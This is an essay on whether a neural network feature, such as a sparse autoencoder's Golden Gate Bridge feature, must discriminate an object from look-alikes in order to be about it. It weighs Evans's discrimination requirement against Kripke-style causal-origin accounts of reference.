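# Must a neural network feature discriminate an object in order to be about it?

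## What it means for a feature to be about one particular thing

A neural network turns an input, such as a passage of text, into an output by passing numbers through many layers of simple units. The values these units take are the network's activations. Training determines what the activations stand for, and researchers in the field of mechanistic interpretability try to work it out afterwards. Much of their work consists of picking out part of the activations, called a feature, and labelling it in ordinary words. In the best-known example, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) reported a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic.

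The claim "this feature is about the Golden Gate Bridge" could mean that the feature becomes active when a text mentions or describes the bridge. It could also mean that the feature responds to anything of that sort, perhaps to big red suspension bridges in general, and that the label is just the most common example. Or it could mean that the feature refers to that one bridge, as the name "Golden Gate Bridge" does, so that an exact copy in another city would be the wrong bridge even if the feature responded to it just as strongly. The usual evidence for a label is a list of the texts on which the feature is most active, which may fit all three readings because most English text about big red suspension bridges is probably about the one in San Francisco.

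### Features and how researchers find them

The simplest candidate for a feature is a single neuron, one of the network's units. Suppose a neuron is strongly active at the word "blue" and close to zero elsewhere, and changing its value by hand moves the output towards or away from blue things. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), we could then conclude that the neuron corresponds to the concept of blue. But many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several concepts with no obvious connection.

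A common explanation for polysemantic neurons is the superposition hypothesis, on which a network encodes more features than it has dimensions. Each feature gets a direction in the space of activations, which is a fixed pattern across many neurons. If there are more directions than dimensions, they cannot all be at right angles, and each neuron takes part in several. This remains a hypothesis for large language models, and Barez and colleagues note that polysemantic neurons can arise even when there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own.

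Researchers use the word "feature" for several things. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists neurons, directions, nodes in a circuit and the elements that a sparse autoencoder learns, and describes the last as dominant today. Those elements are also directions, so a feature is either a neuron or a direction in a network's activations whose activity researchers interpret as standing for something.

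A sparse autoencoder is a second network, which researchers train on the activations of the first in order to find useful directions. Its encoder takes the activations at one point in the model, a list of numbers *x*, and computes from them a much longer list of feature activations *f*₁(*x*), *f*₂(*x*) and so on, none of them negative. Its decoder tries to rebuild *x*. Every feature *i* has a direction *d*ᵢ, and the decoder multiplies each direction by its feature's activation and adds up the results, plus a constant, to get the reconstruction *x̂*. Training adjusts both halves to make the following quantity small, on average over many inputs:

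$$\|x-\hat{x}\|^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i(x)\,\|d_i\|$$

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error. The right-hand term is the sparsity penalty, which grows with each feature's activation and is weighted by λ. The penalty includes the length of *d*ᵢ because the autoencoder could otherwise reduce the penalty by using tiny activations and very long directions. Training therefore favors reconstructing *x* from a handful of features. The largest autoencoder that Templeton and colleagues trained had about 34 million features, of which fewer than 300 were active on an average token (a word or piece of a word).

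The formula has no term for bridges or any other object in the world. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that training on reconstruction alone cannot reliably separate two features that always occur together in the data, so a sparse autoencoder does not reveal a unique set of features. Whether a model "has" a feature for one particular object can also depend on the size of the autoencoder. In the smallest autoencoder of Templeton and colleagues, which had about a million features, a single "San Francisco" feature corresponded to two features in the next size up and eleven in the largest.

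A feature gets its label later, typically from a second language model that reads samples of text on which the feature is active and writes a description. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, stress that such labels are based entirely on activations and not on how the feature affects the model's behaviour.

### Vehicle and content

The word "feature" is ambiguous. *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, collects passages from well-known interpretability papers in which "feature" sometimes means a part of the network and sometimes means something in the input that the network detects, such as a dog's head. Philosophers call the internal item that represents something the vehicle, and what it represents the content. On a map, the printed lines are the vehicle and the territory is the content. In the Claude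 example, the vehicle is a direction in the model's activations and the content, if the label is right, is a bridge. A feature in the sense defined above is always a vehicle, and a researcher could know its direction exactly without knowing its content.

Explaining why a feature is about one particular thing requires what Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, call a theory of content, an account of how a particular content comes to belong to a particular vehicle. Causation alone is not enough. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) gives the example of an internal state caused by a dog. The light reflected from the dog is also on the causal path, so causation doesn't explain why the state represents the dog rather than the light. If a horse in poor light triggers the same state, causation also doesn't explain why the state represents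 a dog rather than a horse. One influential family of theories, teleosemantics, holds that a state represents whatever it has the function of indicating, so a state with the function of indicating dogs is in error when a horse triggers it. Williams and colleagues likewise reserve the word "representation" for components whose function is to carry information about something outside the system and so to drive appropriate behaviour.

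That may be enough for a feature to be about dogs in general, but it is less clearly enough for it to be about one particular dog. A mechanism whose function is to indicate Fido has to rely on how Fido looks or sounds, and another dog can look and sound the same.

### Singular content

Content about one particular object is called singular content. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Singular Propositions* gives as an example the proposition that Mont Blanc is more than 4,000 metres high. The proposition that some music is great is general, because it is about no particular individual. Descriptive cases, such as the proposition that the inventor of bifocals was bald, fall in between. This proposition is about one person, but only because that person satisfies a condition. If somebody else had invented bifocals, the condition would have picked out that person instead.

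A general thought can be true of exactly one thing, so counting objects does not distinguish general thoughts from singular ones. Crane (2011), in *The Singularity of Singular Thought*, borrows the philosopher W. V. Quine's example of "natural satellite of the earth", a general term that is true of only one thing. In Crane's own example, the thought "someone stole my wallet" is general even if there was just one thief. If I see a man leaving the table suspiciously and think "that man stole my wallet", the thought is singular. It is aimed at one particular person, whereas the general thought at most happens to fit one.

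The same distinction applies to features. Templeton and colleagues remark that a model without a dedicated feature for New York City could still specify it by combining a feature for "large non-capital city" with one for "in New York state". That combination would have descriptive content, and descriptions often fit more than one object. Buffalo would fit this one too if a quarter of a million people is enough to make a city large. A feature that is active for only one object in all the text a model has processed might also have descriptive content.

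The philosopher Peter Strawson gave a well-known argument that descriptions alone cannot determine which object a thought is about. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, Sally stands in front of Bill and thinks that he has a stain on his shirt. A distant region of the universe contains an exact duplicate of the scene, including Bill and the stain. Every purely qualitative description that fits Bill also fits his duplicate, yet Sally's thought is plainly about Bill, so something other than a description must connect her thought to him.

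Sally's thought could be about Bill because she can pick him out by sight from everything around her, or because he caused the thought. Similarly, a feature might be about an object only if it discriminates that object from others. This would follow Russell's Principle, the philosopher Gareth Evans's demand that a thinker must be able to distinguish the object of a thought from all other things. Alternatively, a feature might be about the object in which it originates, whether or not it distinguishes that object from its look-alikes, as in causal-origin accounts of words and thoughts.

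Sally meets both conditions, so we can't use her case to choose between them. A language model that has processed only text, however, is connected to the bridge through writers, some of whom saw it. Similarly, people today can think about Plato through a chain of communication that goes back to those who met him. Such a chain can be intact even when the model or person at the end of it is poor at telling the object apart from others.

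### Three places where discrimination can happen

A feature discriminates between two objects if it reliably responds differently to them, or makes the model do so. The difference could be in the feature's activation, its effect on later computation, or the behaviour of the whole model.

A difference in activation is the easiest to observe. Researchers give the model passages about two bridges and check whether the feature is more active on one set. But a difference in activation may not affect the model's output. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, scored features in Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google, in two ways. Both scores use a list of the tokens that the feature's direction favours when it is mapped directly to the model's vocabulary. The input score is the share of the feature's most activating tokens that appear on this list. The output score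 reflects how far the model's predictions shift towards the list when researchers artificially increase the feature's activation, which is called steering.

One feature in an early layer was active on the word "primary" and had an input score of 0.82 and an output score of practically zero. Turning it up did nothing useful, and at high settings the model repeated "school" over and over, as if continuing from "primary". A feature in a later layer had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and at a suitable setting the model wrote of a girl in a crowd, "her hair a mess". Features rarely scored high on both. A feature could therefore distinguish two bridges by its activation but not by its effect on the output, or the reverse.

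A feature's effects are even harder to see from outside when it helps determine which earlier parts of a text the model draws on but matches no recognisable word in the input or output, as *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) describes. One steering experiment also doesn't settle what a feature does, because its effects can vary with context. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) discusses this problem. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) therefore separates six levels of claim about a feature, and warns that recovering a direction does not by itself establish how the network uses it.

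A model can discriminate an object even when none of its known features does. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60 per cent of them. The model may have had other features that the autoencoder missed, or it may have told the remaining boroughs apart by combining less specific features.

Evans's demand is difficult to apply to networks because it applies to thinkers, and a feature is not a thinker. If the model as a whole can tell two bridges apart, one might credit the feature with that ability, because a feature only does anything as part of the model. Or one might require the feature's own activation or effect to differ between the bridges. The same network can meet one of these standards and fail the other.

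### A measure of discrimination

In *Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition*, Bykov, Kopf and colleagues (2023) label neurons in image networks by how well they detect a concept. They measure this with the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the chance that a neuron is more active on a random input that contains the concept than on a random input that does not. The same measure can be used to compare two objects, A and B. The score is then the chance that a random input about A activates the feature more than a random input about B. A score of 1 means that this always happens, and 0.5 means no discrimination. A score near 0 means that the feature discriminates well but is more active for B.

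Bykov and colleagues' formula gives no credit for a tie. Sparse autoencoder features are zero on most inputs, so ties are common, and a feature that is zero on every input would score 0 when it should score 0.5. Counting each tie as half a win fixes this.

In this invented example, a feature has the following activations on four passages about each of three subjects. One subject is Lisbon's 25 de Abril Bridge, a red suspension bridge that looks much like the Golden Gate Bridge.

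| Subject of the passages (invented data) | Activations | Score for the Golden Gate Bridge against this subject |
|---|---|---|
| Golden Gate Bridge | 8, 5, 4, 1 | – |
| 25 de Abril Bridge | 7, 6, 3, 2 | 0.5 |
| Baking bread | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1 |

Pairing each of the four Golden Gate Bridge passages with each of the four Lisbon passages gives sixteen pairs. The Golden Gate passage with an activation of 8 has the higher activation in all four of its pairs, the passages with 5 and 4 in two each, and the passage with 1 in none. That makes eight pairs out of sixteen, or 0.5, so the feature does no better than chance at separating the bridge from its look-alike in Lisbon. Against the bread passages, the Golden Gate passage has the higher activation in all sixteen pairs, so the feature separates the bridge from bread perfectly.

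A score thus applies to a particular pair of objects, and testing against random material can hide a failure to distinguish the pair that matters. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026) compares a neuron's activation on images made to match its label with its activation on random images, since a high average alone would not show that the neuron is specific to anything. This comparison helps detect a neuron that is active for everything, but does little to detect one that is active for look-alikes. Bykov and colleagues' main image set has 50,000 pictures, 50 in each of 1,000 classes. A neuron that separated one class perfectly from 998 others, but did no better than chance against the remaining one, would still score 0.9995 overall.

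The same comparison applies to the other two places, with a different number replacing the activation. For a feature's effect, this number can be the change in the model's prediction when researchers set the feature to zero. For the whole model, it can be the probability the model gives to an answer that is true of A and false of B.

A claim that a feature is about one particular object should be tested by comparing that object with the others the feature might be about, such as look-alikes and namesakes. Even if the feature distinguished the object perfectly from all of them, that would not settle what the feature is about, because a feature for natural satellites of the earth would single out the moon as well as a feature for the moon would.

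## Two steel balls that look the same: Evans's case for discrimination

The main source for the view that thinking of an object requires discriminating it is Gareth Evans's *The Varieties of Reference* (1982). Evans argues for the view with two stories about steel balls, which Openshaw retells in detail in *Singular Representation* (2018).

Evans imagines a man who sees two identical-looking steel balls hanging from the same point and spinning around it. Some time later, everything he believes about one ball he also believes about the other. If he now tries to wonder whether "that ball" is in Warsaw, Evans thinks he fails, because nothing makes this a thought about one ball rather than the other. A supporter of a causal-origin account can agree. The man saw both balls and remembers both, so his thought does not originate from one more than the other.

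In the other story, the man sees one ball on Monday, then loses all memory of the visit after a blow to the head. On Tuesday he goes back, thinking it is his first visit, and sees a different ball that looks just the same. Later he remembers "that ball". The memory comes entirely from Tuesday's ball, but he no longer knows when or where he saw it. Evans denies that the man is thinking of Tuesday's ball, though that answer seems natural and Evans himself finds it tempting.

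Suppose someone puts Tuesday's ball in front of the man. He might say that it is the ball he remembers, but he would say the same about Monday's. He would score 0.5 on the measure of discrimination introduced above. Evans adds that the man could do nothing else to show that his thought is about one ball rather than the other.

Evans also assumes that the man does not think of the ball as the one his memory comes from. If he did, he would have a description that fits only Tuesday's ball, and the story would no longer be a problem case.

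### How Russell's Principle works

Bertrand Russell held that we cannot make a judgment about something without knowing what we are judging about. He thought we have this knowledge only of a few things, such as the colours and sounds we immediately experience, and not of physical objects. Evans kept this requirement, which he called Russell's Principle, but took the knowledge to be an ability to discriminate the object from other things.

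Grush (2018), in *Understanding Evans*, sets out three ways of having this ability. A thinker may perceive the object now and be able to locate it, be able to recognise it when it turns up again, or know facts that are true of nothing else. The man with amnesia meets none of these conditions. Tuesday's ball is out of sight, he would mistake Monday's ball for it, and everything he could say about it is also true of Monday's ball.

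A thinker can discriminate an object, in Evans's sense, even if it looks the same as others. If both balls were hanging in front of the man now, he could think about the one on the left, because he could walk over and touch it. Evans can answer Strawson's example of Sally and Bill in the same way, because Sally can walk up to Bill, whereas her duplicate can only walk up to Bill's duplicate.

It is less obvious why thinking of an object should require any such ability. Evans's answer starts from what he calls the Generality Constraint. Someone who can think that Alice is slim must also be able to think that Alice is walking, that she is the mayor, and so on for every property they have a concept of. Evans explains this by saying that all these thoughts draw on a single ability, which he calls an Idea of Alice.

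He then asks what the thinker has to know for one ability to do all this work. Every object, he holds, has a fundamental ground of difference, which is whatever makes it different from all other things of its kind. For the number 3 this is its place in the series of numbers, and for a statue it is the position it occupies at a given time. A thinker who identifies an object in these terms, for example as the statue at a certain place and time, has a fundamental Idea of it. If δ stands for any fundamental Idea of the right kind, and *a* for some other way of thinking of an object, such as "that ball", the account runs as follows:

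1. Having the concept of a property, such as being red, means knowing what it would be for "δ is red" to be true.
2. Having an Idea *a* means knowing what it would be for "δ = *a*" to be true.
3. Someone who knows both of these things also knows what it would be for "*a* is red" to be true. Since the same goes for every other property, the Generality Constraint is satisfied.

The man with amnesia fails at the second step. Let δ be "the steel ball now on the table". Nothing the man knows or can do settles whether Tuesday's ball must be on the table for "that ball is the steel ball now on the table" to be true, or whether Monday's would do. So in Evans's view he has no Idea of the ball and cannot think about it.

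The account relies heavily on the notion of knowing what it would be for something to be true, which Evans admitted he could not explain in general. Sainsbury (2025), in *"Adequate Ideas" and Proper Names*, points out that a thinker must already understand "that ball" to know what it would be for that ball to be the one on the table. The knowledge therefore can't easily explain how "that ball" comes to be about anything. The requirement may also be too easy to meet. The man with amnesia could say that the statement is true if the ball he saw is now on the table, and it is hard to say what further knowledge he lacks without assuming that he must be able to tell the balls apart.

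### The photograph model

Evans calls the causal-origin account of thoughts the photograph model. A photograph is of whichever ball was in front of the camera, even if another ball looks exactly the same. On this model, a thought is likewise about whichever ball caused it.

Evans objects that a difference in causal history alone need not affect what the thinker is aware of, and that it is then unclear how it could affect what the thinker is thinking. If the man had instead lost his memory of Tuesday and kept his memory of Monday, his mental picture and everything he could do would be the same. But on the photograph model, he would be thinking of the other ball.

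A defender of the photograph model could accept this result, because Evans himself has to say that Sally and her duplicate are thinking of different people, although everything seems the same to both of them. His argument therefore has to rest on a difference in abilities, not on awareness alone. Sally and her duplicate can walk up to different people, whereas the man is no more able to pick out one ball than the other, whichever visit he forgets.

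Evans does accept something like the photograph model for information, as opposed to thought. His example is a photograph of a red ball on a yellow square. He writes its content as a formula with variables in place of names:

$$\text{Red}(x)\wedge\text{Ball}(x)\wedge\text{Yellow}(y)\wedge\text{Square}(y)\wedge\text{OnTopOf}(x,y)$$

A photograph of a red ball on a yellow square fits any red ball on any yellow square. It is still *of* one particular ball and square, because these are the objects we would have to compare it with to check whether the camera was working properly.

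The philosopher Tyler Burge argued in 2010 that this is incoherent. If the content represents no particular ball, he says, we cannot evaluate its accuracy against one particular ball. Grush replies that Burge has confused the accuracy of the content with the accuracy of the mechanism that produced it. A witness might see Fat Tony hand some loot to Two-Gun Rathbone but write only "X handed the loot to Y". That sentence may be just as true of some other crime, but to judge whether the witness is reliable, we would have to check it against the crime the witness saw.

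I think Grush is right about this, and the distinction is useful. The man's memory can be of Tuesday's ball without enabling him to think about that ball. Similarly, the information in a network's feature might come from one particular bridge even though the feature is not about that bridge.

Evans still has to explain why it seems natural to say that the man means Tuesday's ball. He suggests that we often describe people's thoughts in terms of what would fulfil their aims. If someone comes into an office to complain, the receptionist may say "Then you want to see Mr. X", even if the visitor has never heard of Mr. X. If a student says that the spark in an engine occurs in the carburettor, another student may say "he means the cylinder", even if the speaker doesn't know what a cylinder is. People who remember something generally aim to think about whatever their memory comes from. We know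 that the man has this aim and that Tuesday's ball would fulfil it, so we say that he means that ball.

Burge objected that this makes perceptual belief depend on language, although animals and small children have such beliefs without it. But as Grush points out, Evans is explaining why observers describe the man as they do, and the same observers might describe an animal in the same way. A better objection is that Evans's examples differ from the story of the balls. The visitor has had no contact with Mr. X, whereas the man has seen Tuesday's ball and remembers it. Evans shows how we could come to say that the man means Tuesday's ball even if he doesn't, but this gives no independent reason to believe that he doesn't.

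### Origin and discrimination together

Evans requires both causal origin and discrimination for thoughts based on perception, memory or what other people say. The object that the thinker can discriminate has to be the source of the information. When it is, Evans calls the thought well-grounded.

In each of the other four combinations, the thinker seems to have a thought about a particular object but does not. The guest and clown examples in this table are invented.

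| Source of the information | Object the thinker can discriminate | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One object | None | The man with amnesia remembers Tuesday's ball but cannot tell it from Monday's. |
| One object | A different object | A woman remembers a guest from a party and can identify him only as "the guest who sang", but it was another guest who sang. |
| None | One object | A woman mistakes a dream for a memory of "the clown at my fifth birthday party". There was a clown, but she never saw or heard of him. |
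| None | None | A traveller sees a mirage and thinks "that oasis is a good place to water my camels". |

In the two cases with a source, the photograph model implies that the man is thinking of Tuesday's ball and the woman is thinking of the guest she remembers, despite her false beliefs about him. If discrimination were enough by itself, she would instead be thinking of the singer, and the woman who had the dream would be thinking of the real clown. Evans rejects all four answers.

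Showing that a network feature distinguishes an object from its look-alikes would establish only one of Evans's two conditions. We would also need to know that the information in the feature came from that object.

### Which look-alikes count

Evans holds that only some look-alikes can prevent us from thinking about an object. He recognises that if we had to be able to tell an object from everything else by its appearance, we could hardly ever think about something we remember. There may, for example, be another cat somewhere that looks just like the one we saw yesterday.

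Evans gives the example of a man watching a flock of sheep on a mountainside who sees one of them cough. The sheep looks distinctive enough for him to pick it out later from the rest of the flock, but he could not tell it from another sheep across the valley. Evans holds that the man can recognise the sheep that coughed, and so can think about it, if he would pick it out by its appearance, he would not pick out any other sheep within what Evans calls the area of search, and it is the sheep that his memory comes from.

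The man centres the area of search on the place where he thinks he last saw the sheep. Its size depends on how much time has passed, how likely he thinks the sheep is to have moved, and how fast. An area of search does not help the man with amnesia, because he has forgotten where and when he saw the ball.

Openshaw argues that, for Evans, the sheep across the valley doesn't count because the man could rule it out himself if he learned where it was, since he has an idea of where his own sheep must be. Distance alone is not the reason, though philosophers say something similar about knowledge. A driver who sees a real barn can know that it is a barn even if some distant county is full of fake barn fronts that would have fooled her. Evans's limit instead depends on the man's own estimate of where his sheep could be, which can be wrong. If his sheep has wandered much further than he supposes,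 Evans seems committed to saying that he can no longer think about it on the basis of his memory, however clear the memory is. Openshaw finds this implausible, and so do I.

Openshaw also describes a woman, Akira, who owns two identical copies of Evans's book, one at her office and one at home. She can tell them apart by where they are. Fires then destroy both copies, and she replaces them with new ones that look the same. She may have a vivid memory of the old copy on her office desk, but she would now mistake the new copy for it. Evans could reply that Akira can still think of the old one by description, as the copy that burned at the office. But then the description alone determines which copy she is thinking of, without any help from her vivid memory.

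It is also hard to say what in a network would correspond to the area of search. A language model that processes only text doesn't estimate how far a bridge could have moved. Researchers who test a feature would have to decide in some other way which look-alikes count, perhaps by which ones occur in the text the model processes.

### What the thinker did and what the thinker can do

The philosopher Michael Devitt argued in 1974 that which object a person identifies depends on what the person did, not on what they could or would do. On this view, the man with amnesia is thinking of Tuesday's ball because his memory comes from seeing it, even though he cannot pick it out today.

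Evans answers that this reply misunderstands what it is to know what would make a thought true. He says such knowledge is a capacity, and whether someone has a capacity now must depend on what they can do now. He may be right about capacities, but Devitt could agree and still deny that thinking of an object requires a capacity of this kind, which is the point in dispute. Millikan (1993), in *Knowing What I'm Thinking Of*, rejects arguments of this form. In Millikan's view, an account of thought is a theory about how thought works, so a conflict with our existing concept of knowing something is no objection to it.

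Sainsbury goes further and argues that the story of the balls supports the photograph model. Tuesday's ball is the only one the man remembers, so a fact already relates him to that ball and no other. Evans also requires the man to appreciate this fact, and Sainsbury sees no justification for that requirement. It has the strange consequence that the man can become able to think about Tuesday's ball by reflecting that the ball he has in mind must be the one his memory comes from, although he has learned nothing new about it.

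Not everyone reads Evans as allowing this way out. Hilary Putnam, reviewing the book in 1983 in *A Technical Philosopher* (London Review of Books), took Evans to hold that "whichever ball caused this memory" only indicates how the man might get an Idea of the ball. Grush, whose reading is closer to Openshaw's, holds that someone who watches a footballer on television and has no way of locating him can still think of him by description, as the source of the pictures.

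Putnam also offers a counterexample. Someone sees an eagle and thinks "that eagle flew by very fast", but does not remember, even briefly, which way they were looking. They have not acquired an ability to locate the eagle, so Evans's view would imply that they had no thought about it. Evans might answer that they can think of it as the eagle that flew past a moment ago. This works if there was only one eagle. If there were two that looked alike, and the person noticed only one, the case raises the same problem as the steel balls, and it seems even harder to believe that a person who has just watched an eagle fly past cannot think about it.

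Putnam's broader complaint is that nobody can say exactly what a person must be able to do in order to think about an eagle, an elm tree or water, or why we should expect a finite list of abilities that does not already mention thinking about those things. Evans could reply that we often know people have an ability without being able to list everything it involves. But without some specification, it is hard to tell whether a borderline case meets his requirement.

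Burge objects to the requirement itself, arguing that we can think of a person by name without knowing anything that distinguishes them from everyone else. Grush replies that Burge relies on arguments about what words refer to, and Evans separates referring to someone by name from being able to think about them.

### Mirrors and misleading locations

Evans's requirement also seems too strict for some objects in plain view. Openshaw describes a case in which you enter a restaurant, look to your left and see a waiter clearing a table. You wonder whether he is clearing it for someone else. Then you glance to the right and realise that you were looking into a mirror and that the waiter is on your right. Surely you were wondering about the waiter all along. But if you had acted on your thought, you would have walked towards a place where there was no waiter, so, according to Openshaw, Evans has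 to deny that you had the thought you believed you had.

John Campbell's example adds a look-alike. A woman sees a tomato reflected in a mirror that she doesn't know is there. The mirror stands at 45 degrees to her line of sight, and another tomato is hidden behind it, where the reflected one appears to be. Her information comes from the reflected tomato, but she would point to the place where the hidden one is. Campbell thinks that she is referring to the tomato she sees, and that Evans cannot agree.

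Grush answers that Evans never required the thinker to know straight away where the object is. Evans's examples include a person who can hear a beetle eating inside a beam and can gradually home in on it. Another person wears prisms that shift or invert everything they see, but can still find an object by keeping it in sight. The test is whether the thinker could locate the object using all their practical skills. A customer who moves around a restaurant, or just turns their head, will usually discover a mirror quickly. Evans doesn't discuss a person who is unaware of the prisms, and Grush notes that Evans could also have said that such a person fails to refer. Grush finds the tomato case borderline.

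The more generous reading gives the better answer about the waiter, but it makes the requirement depend on which further steps count as using one's own abilities. The customer can still see the waiter and follow the line of sight to him. The man with amnesia can't find out which ball he remembers by looking around, but somebody who had kept track of both balls could tell him. If asking such a person counts as one of his abilities, he can discriminate Tuesday's ball after all.

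### Weaker versions of the principle

Millikan tells almost exactly this story. Years later, the philosopher who staged the experiment turns up, takes the remembered ball out of his pocket and explains what happened. The man can now correctly match the ball he sees with the ball he remembers, so this was always possible in principle. He has to understand a description such as "the ball you remember", but in Millikan's view only an animal or an infant would fail to. A single feature in a network doesn't understand descriptions either, so at best the model as a whole could use the philosopher's explanation.

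Millikan's own account keeps the idea that we must know what we are thinking of, but weakens it. She takes this knowledge to be a practical ability to recognise when two of our thoughts are about the same thing, which she calls coidentifying them. Suppose a person sees a woman walking up the street and takes her to be Alice. The next day, they hear that the mayor is in Washington, take the mayor to be Alice, and conclude that Alice is in Washington. If these matches are correct, and not just by luck, the person knows whom they are thinking of. This knowledge can't be knowledge *that* one is thinking of Alice. To know that, one would already have to be thinking of her, and if this again required knowing that one was thinking of her, there would be no end to it. There is also evidence that children can't think about thoughts until well after they speak fluently, and they can presumably think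 about their mothers before then.

People sometimes fail at things they are able to do. Someone who knows how to walk may trip, and someone who can recognise Alice may mistake a stranger for her. Most abilities can also be exercised in several ways. Millikan can recognise her daughters by their faces, their voices, the sound of their feet, their handwriting and dozens of descriptions. Knowing what one is thinking of is therefore a matter of degree. The lowest degree may be necessary for thought, but nobody reaches the highest, because there are always some circumstances in which we would fail to recognise even a person we know well.

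A lucky match still doesn't count for Millikan, because she thinks an ability depends on a mechanism that evolution designed, or learning tuned, to do the job. Her account is therefore related to the teleosemantic theories described earlier. Without the philosopher's help, the man with amnesia could match his memory with the right ball only by accident. On this account, a feature would not need to distinguish an object perfectly from every look-alike to be about it, but some mechanism with the function of keeping track of that object would have to be at work.

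Gersel (2017), in *Discriminatory Capacities, Russell's Principle, and the Importance of Losing Sight of Objects*, reinterprets Evans more radically. Evans's view has few followers, and critics have repeatedly accused him of giving no argument for it. Gersel thinks they have mistaken its purpose. On this reading, Evans introduced Russell's Principle because our concepts need a certain functional complexity before we can have objective thoughts, that is, thoughts about a world that exists whether or not we are perceiving it. He did not introduce it to explain what fixes the referent of a thought. For Gersel, the type of thought a person is having depends on the inferences it allows them to make.

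If this is right, the demand for discrimination need not compete with causal origin. Discrimination could be part of what it takes to think about objects at all, while something else, possibly causal origin, determines which object a thought is about. This fits poorly with Evans's treatment of the man with amnesia, who presumably has plenty of other objective thoughts and lacks only a way of telling two balls apart. But Evans's critics could accept that the man can think about Tuesday's ball because he can think about objects in general and this is the one he remembers.

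## A speaker who can name someone but not identify them: the case for causal origin

The best-known arguments for causal origin are about names. In *Naming and Necessity* (1980), the philosopher Saul Kripke describes a man who has heard of Richard Feynman "in the market place or elsewhere" and can't remember who mentioned him. The man knows that Feynman is a famous physicist, but he doesn't know what a Feynman diagram is and would have trouble telling Feynman from Murray Gell-Mann, another famous physicist. Yet when he says "Feynman is a physicist", he seems to be talking about Feynman, not Gell-Mann.

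Kripke was arguing against the description theory of names, which he attributed to Russell and Gottlob Frege. The theory holds that a name refers to whichever object fits the description speakers associate with it. "A famous physicist" fits many people, so the theory implies that the man isn't referring to anyone in particular. John Searle had replaced the single description with a bundle of descriptions, most of which the referent has to satisfy, but Kripke's man doesn't have such a bundle.

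A speaker may even have nothing but false information about the person they name. Koch, in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, imagines Martha, who has been living with an isolated community in the South Pacific and first hears of Barack Obama from a conspiracy theorist. All he tells her is that Obama was not born in the United States. Martha can still ask other people whether Obama is alive, and she will be asking about Obama. In *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, a reply to Koch, someone overhears a conversation about Botticelli and takes Botticelli to be a kind of pasta. This person can still correctly report that the others were talking about Botticelli.

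### How a chain of speakers keeps the referent

Kripke's explanation of these cases has three parts:

1. Someone gives an object its name, by pointing at it or by describing it. Parents usually name a baby who is in front of them. Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, give an example that uses a description: let "Alfred" be the name of the first person to buy a copy of their book.
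2. Other people hear the name and begin to use it, intending to refer to whatever the person they heard it from refers to. Further people hear it from them, and so on.
3. A speaker at the far end of this chain refers to the object at its beginning.

The intention matters because people also reuse names. If Kripke hears the name "Napoleon" and decides it would suit his pet aardvark, he has not joined the chain that leads back to the emperor.

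According to Koch, the speaker need only intend to refer to whoever the others refer to. If he had to intend to refer to a particular person, such as Feynman, he would have to know who Feynman is, and the point of Kripke's account is that he need not. Koch thinks even the less specific intention is necessary only when the speaker first picks up the name. We use names more or less automatically, so afterwards it is enough that we don't decide to use the name for something else.

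This mechanism doesn't require the speaker to discriminate the referent. Cappelen and Dever point out that we could know everything that had happened to a speaker and still not know whom the speaker was referring to, because the chain may have begun before the speaker was born. If the same is true of neural networks, researchers might be unable to tell what a network's states are about even from a complete description of its internal workings.

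### When the description fits the wrong man

In another of Kripke's cases, speakers do have a description that fits exactly one person, but it is the wrong person. The only thing many people know about Kurt Gödel is that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. Suppose a man named Schmidt actually found the proof and Gödel took the credit. According to the description theory, these people are talking about Schmidt when they say "Gödel", so what they say about the proof is true. Kripke thinks they are talking about Gödel and are wrong about who found the proof.

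Not everybody shares this judgment. Machery, Mallon, Nichols and Stich argued that speakers in Hong Kong take "Gödel" in this story to refer to Schmidt. But the Gödel story is only one of Kripke's many arguments against the description theory, as Stanley (2008) notes in *What Kripke Should Have Said*. In the Feynman case, for example, nobody plays Schmidt's role, since the description "a famous physicist" fits Gell-Mann no better than it fits Feynman.

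Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, give a more everyday version of the Gödel case. Luke, who is taking a logic class, has never heard of the mathematician Giuseppe Peano until he reads a one-sentence article: "In 1931, Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete." He then sends a friend a text message saying that Peano proved this. The only substantial thing Luke believes about Peano is true of Gödel instead, and he has no ability to discriminate between the two men. But his message is false, and it is false because of what Peano did and didn't do. (Someone who thinks that "Gödel" refers to Schmidt might also disagree about this.)

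Luke does have one description that fits Peano, "the person whom people call 'Peano'". This resembles "the ball my memory comes from", which would have helped the man with amnesia. But Luke's description fits Peano only because other people already use the name for him, so it can't explain how the name came to refer to him.

### Madagascar and the dominant source

Evans was an early critic of Kripke's account, but he agreed that fitting a description is not enough. *Evans: "The Causal Theory of Names"*, a University of Washington handout on Evans's 1973 paper, illustrates this with a man named Tom, who believes that the oldest living European is Norwegian. That person is in fact an Italian named Giuseppe. It would be absurd to say that Tom believes Giuseppe to be Norwegian, because Tom has never had anything to do with him.

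Evans also denied that a unique description is necessary. He asked what makes it the case that you love one identical twin and not the other. The handout's answer is that you have met only that twin. This is surprisingly close to the photograph model, which Evans later rejected. But unlike the man who remembers a steel ball, the lover knows where to find the right one.

Evans disagreed with Kripke about which causal connection matters. In one of his examples, a man in a pub joins a conversation about somebody called Louis and asks, "What did Louis do then?" The others mean Louis XIII of France. Later, the man has forgotten the conversation and says he thinks Louis was a basketball player. On Kripke's account he is still talking about the king, and Evans thought this gave the original naming an almost magical power. Sainsbury sees nothing odd in the case. The man wanted to use the name as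 the others did, and he succeeded without knowing whom they meant. Similarly, a detective can think about the victim's husband, Harry, without knowing that Harry is the murderer.

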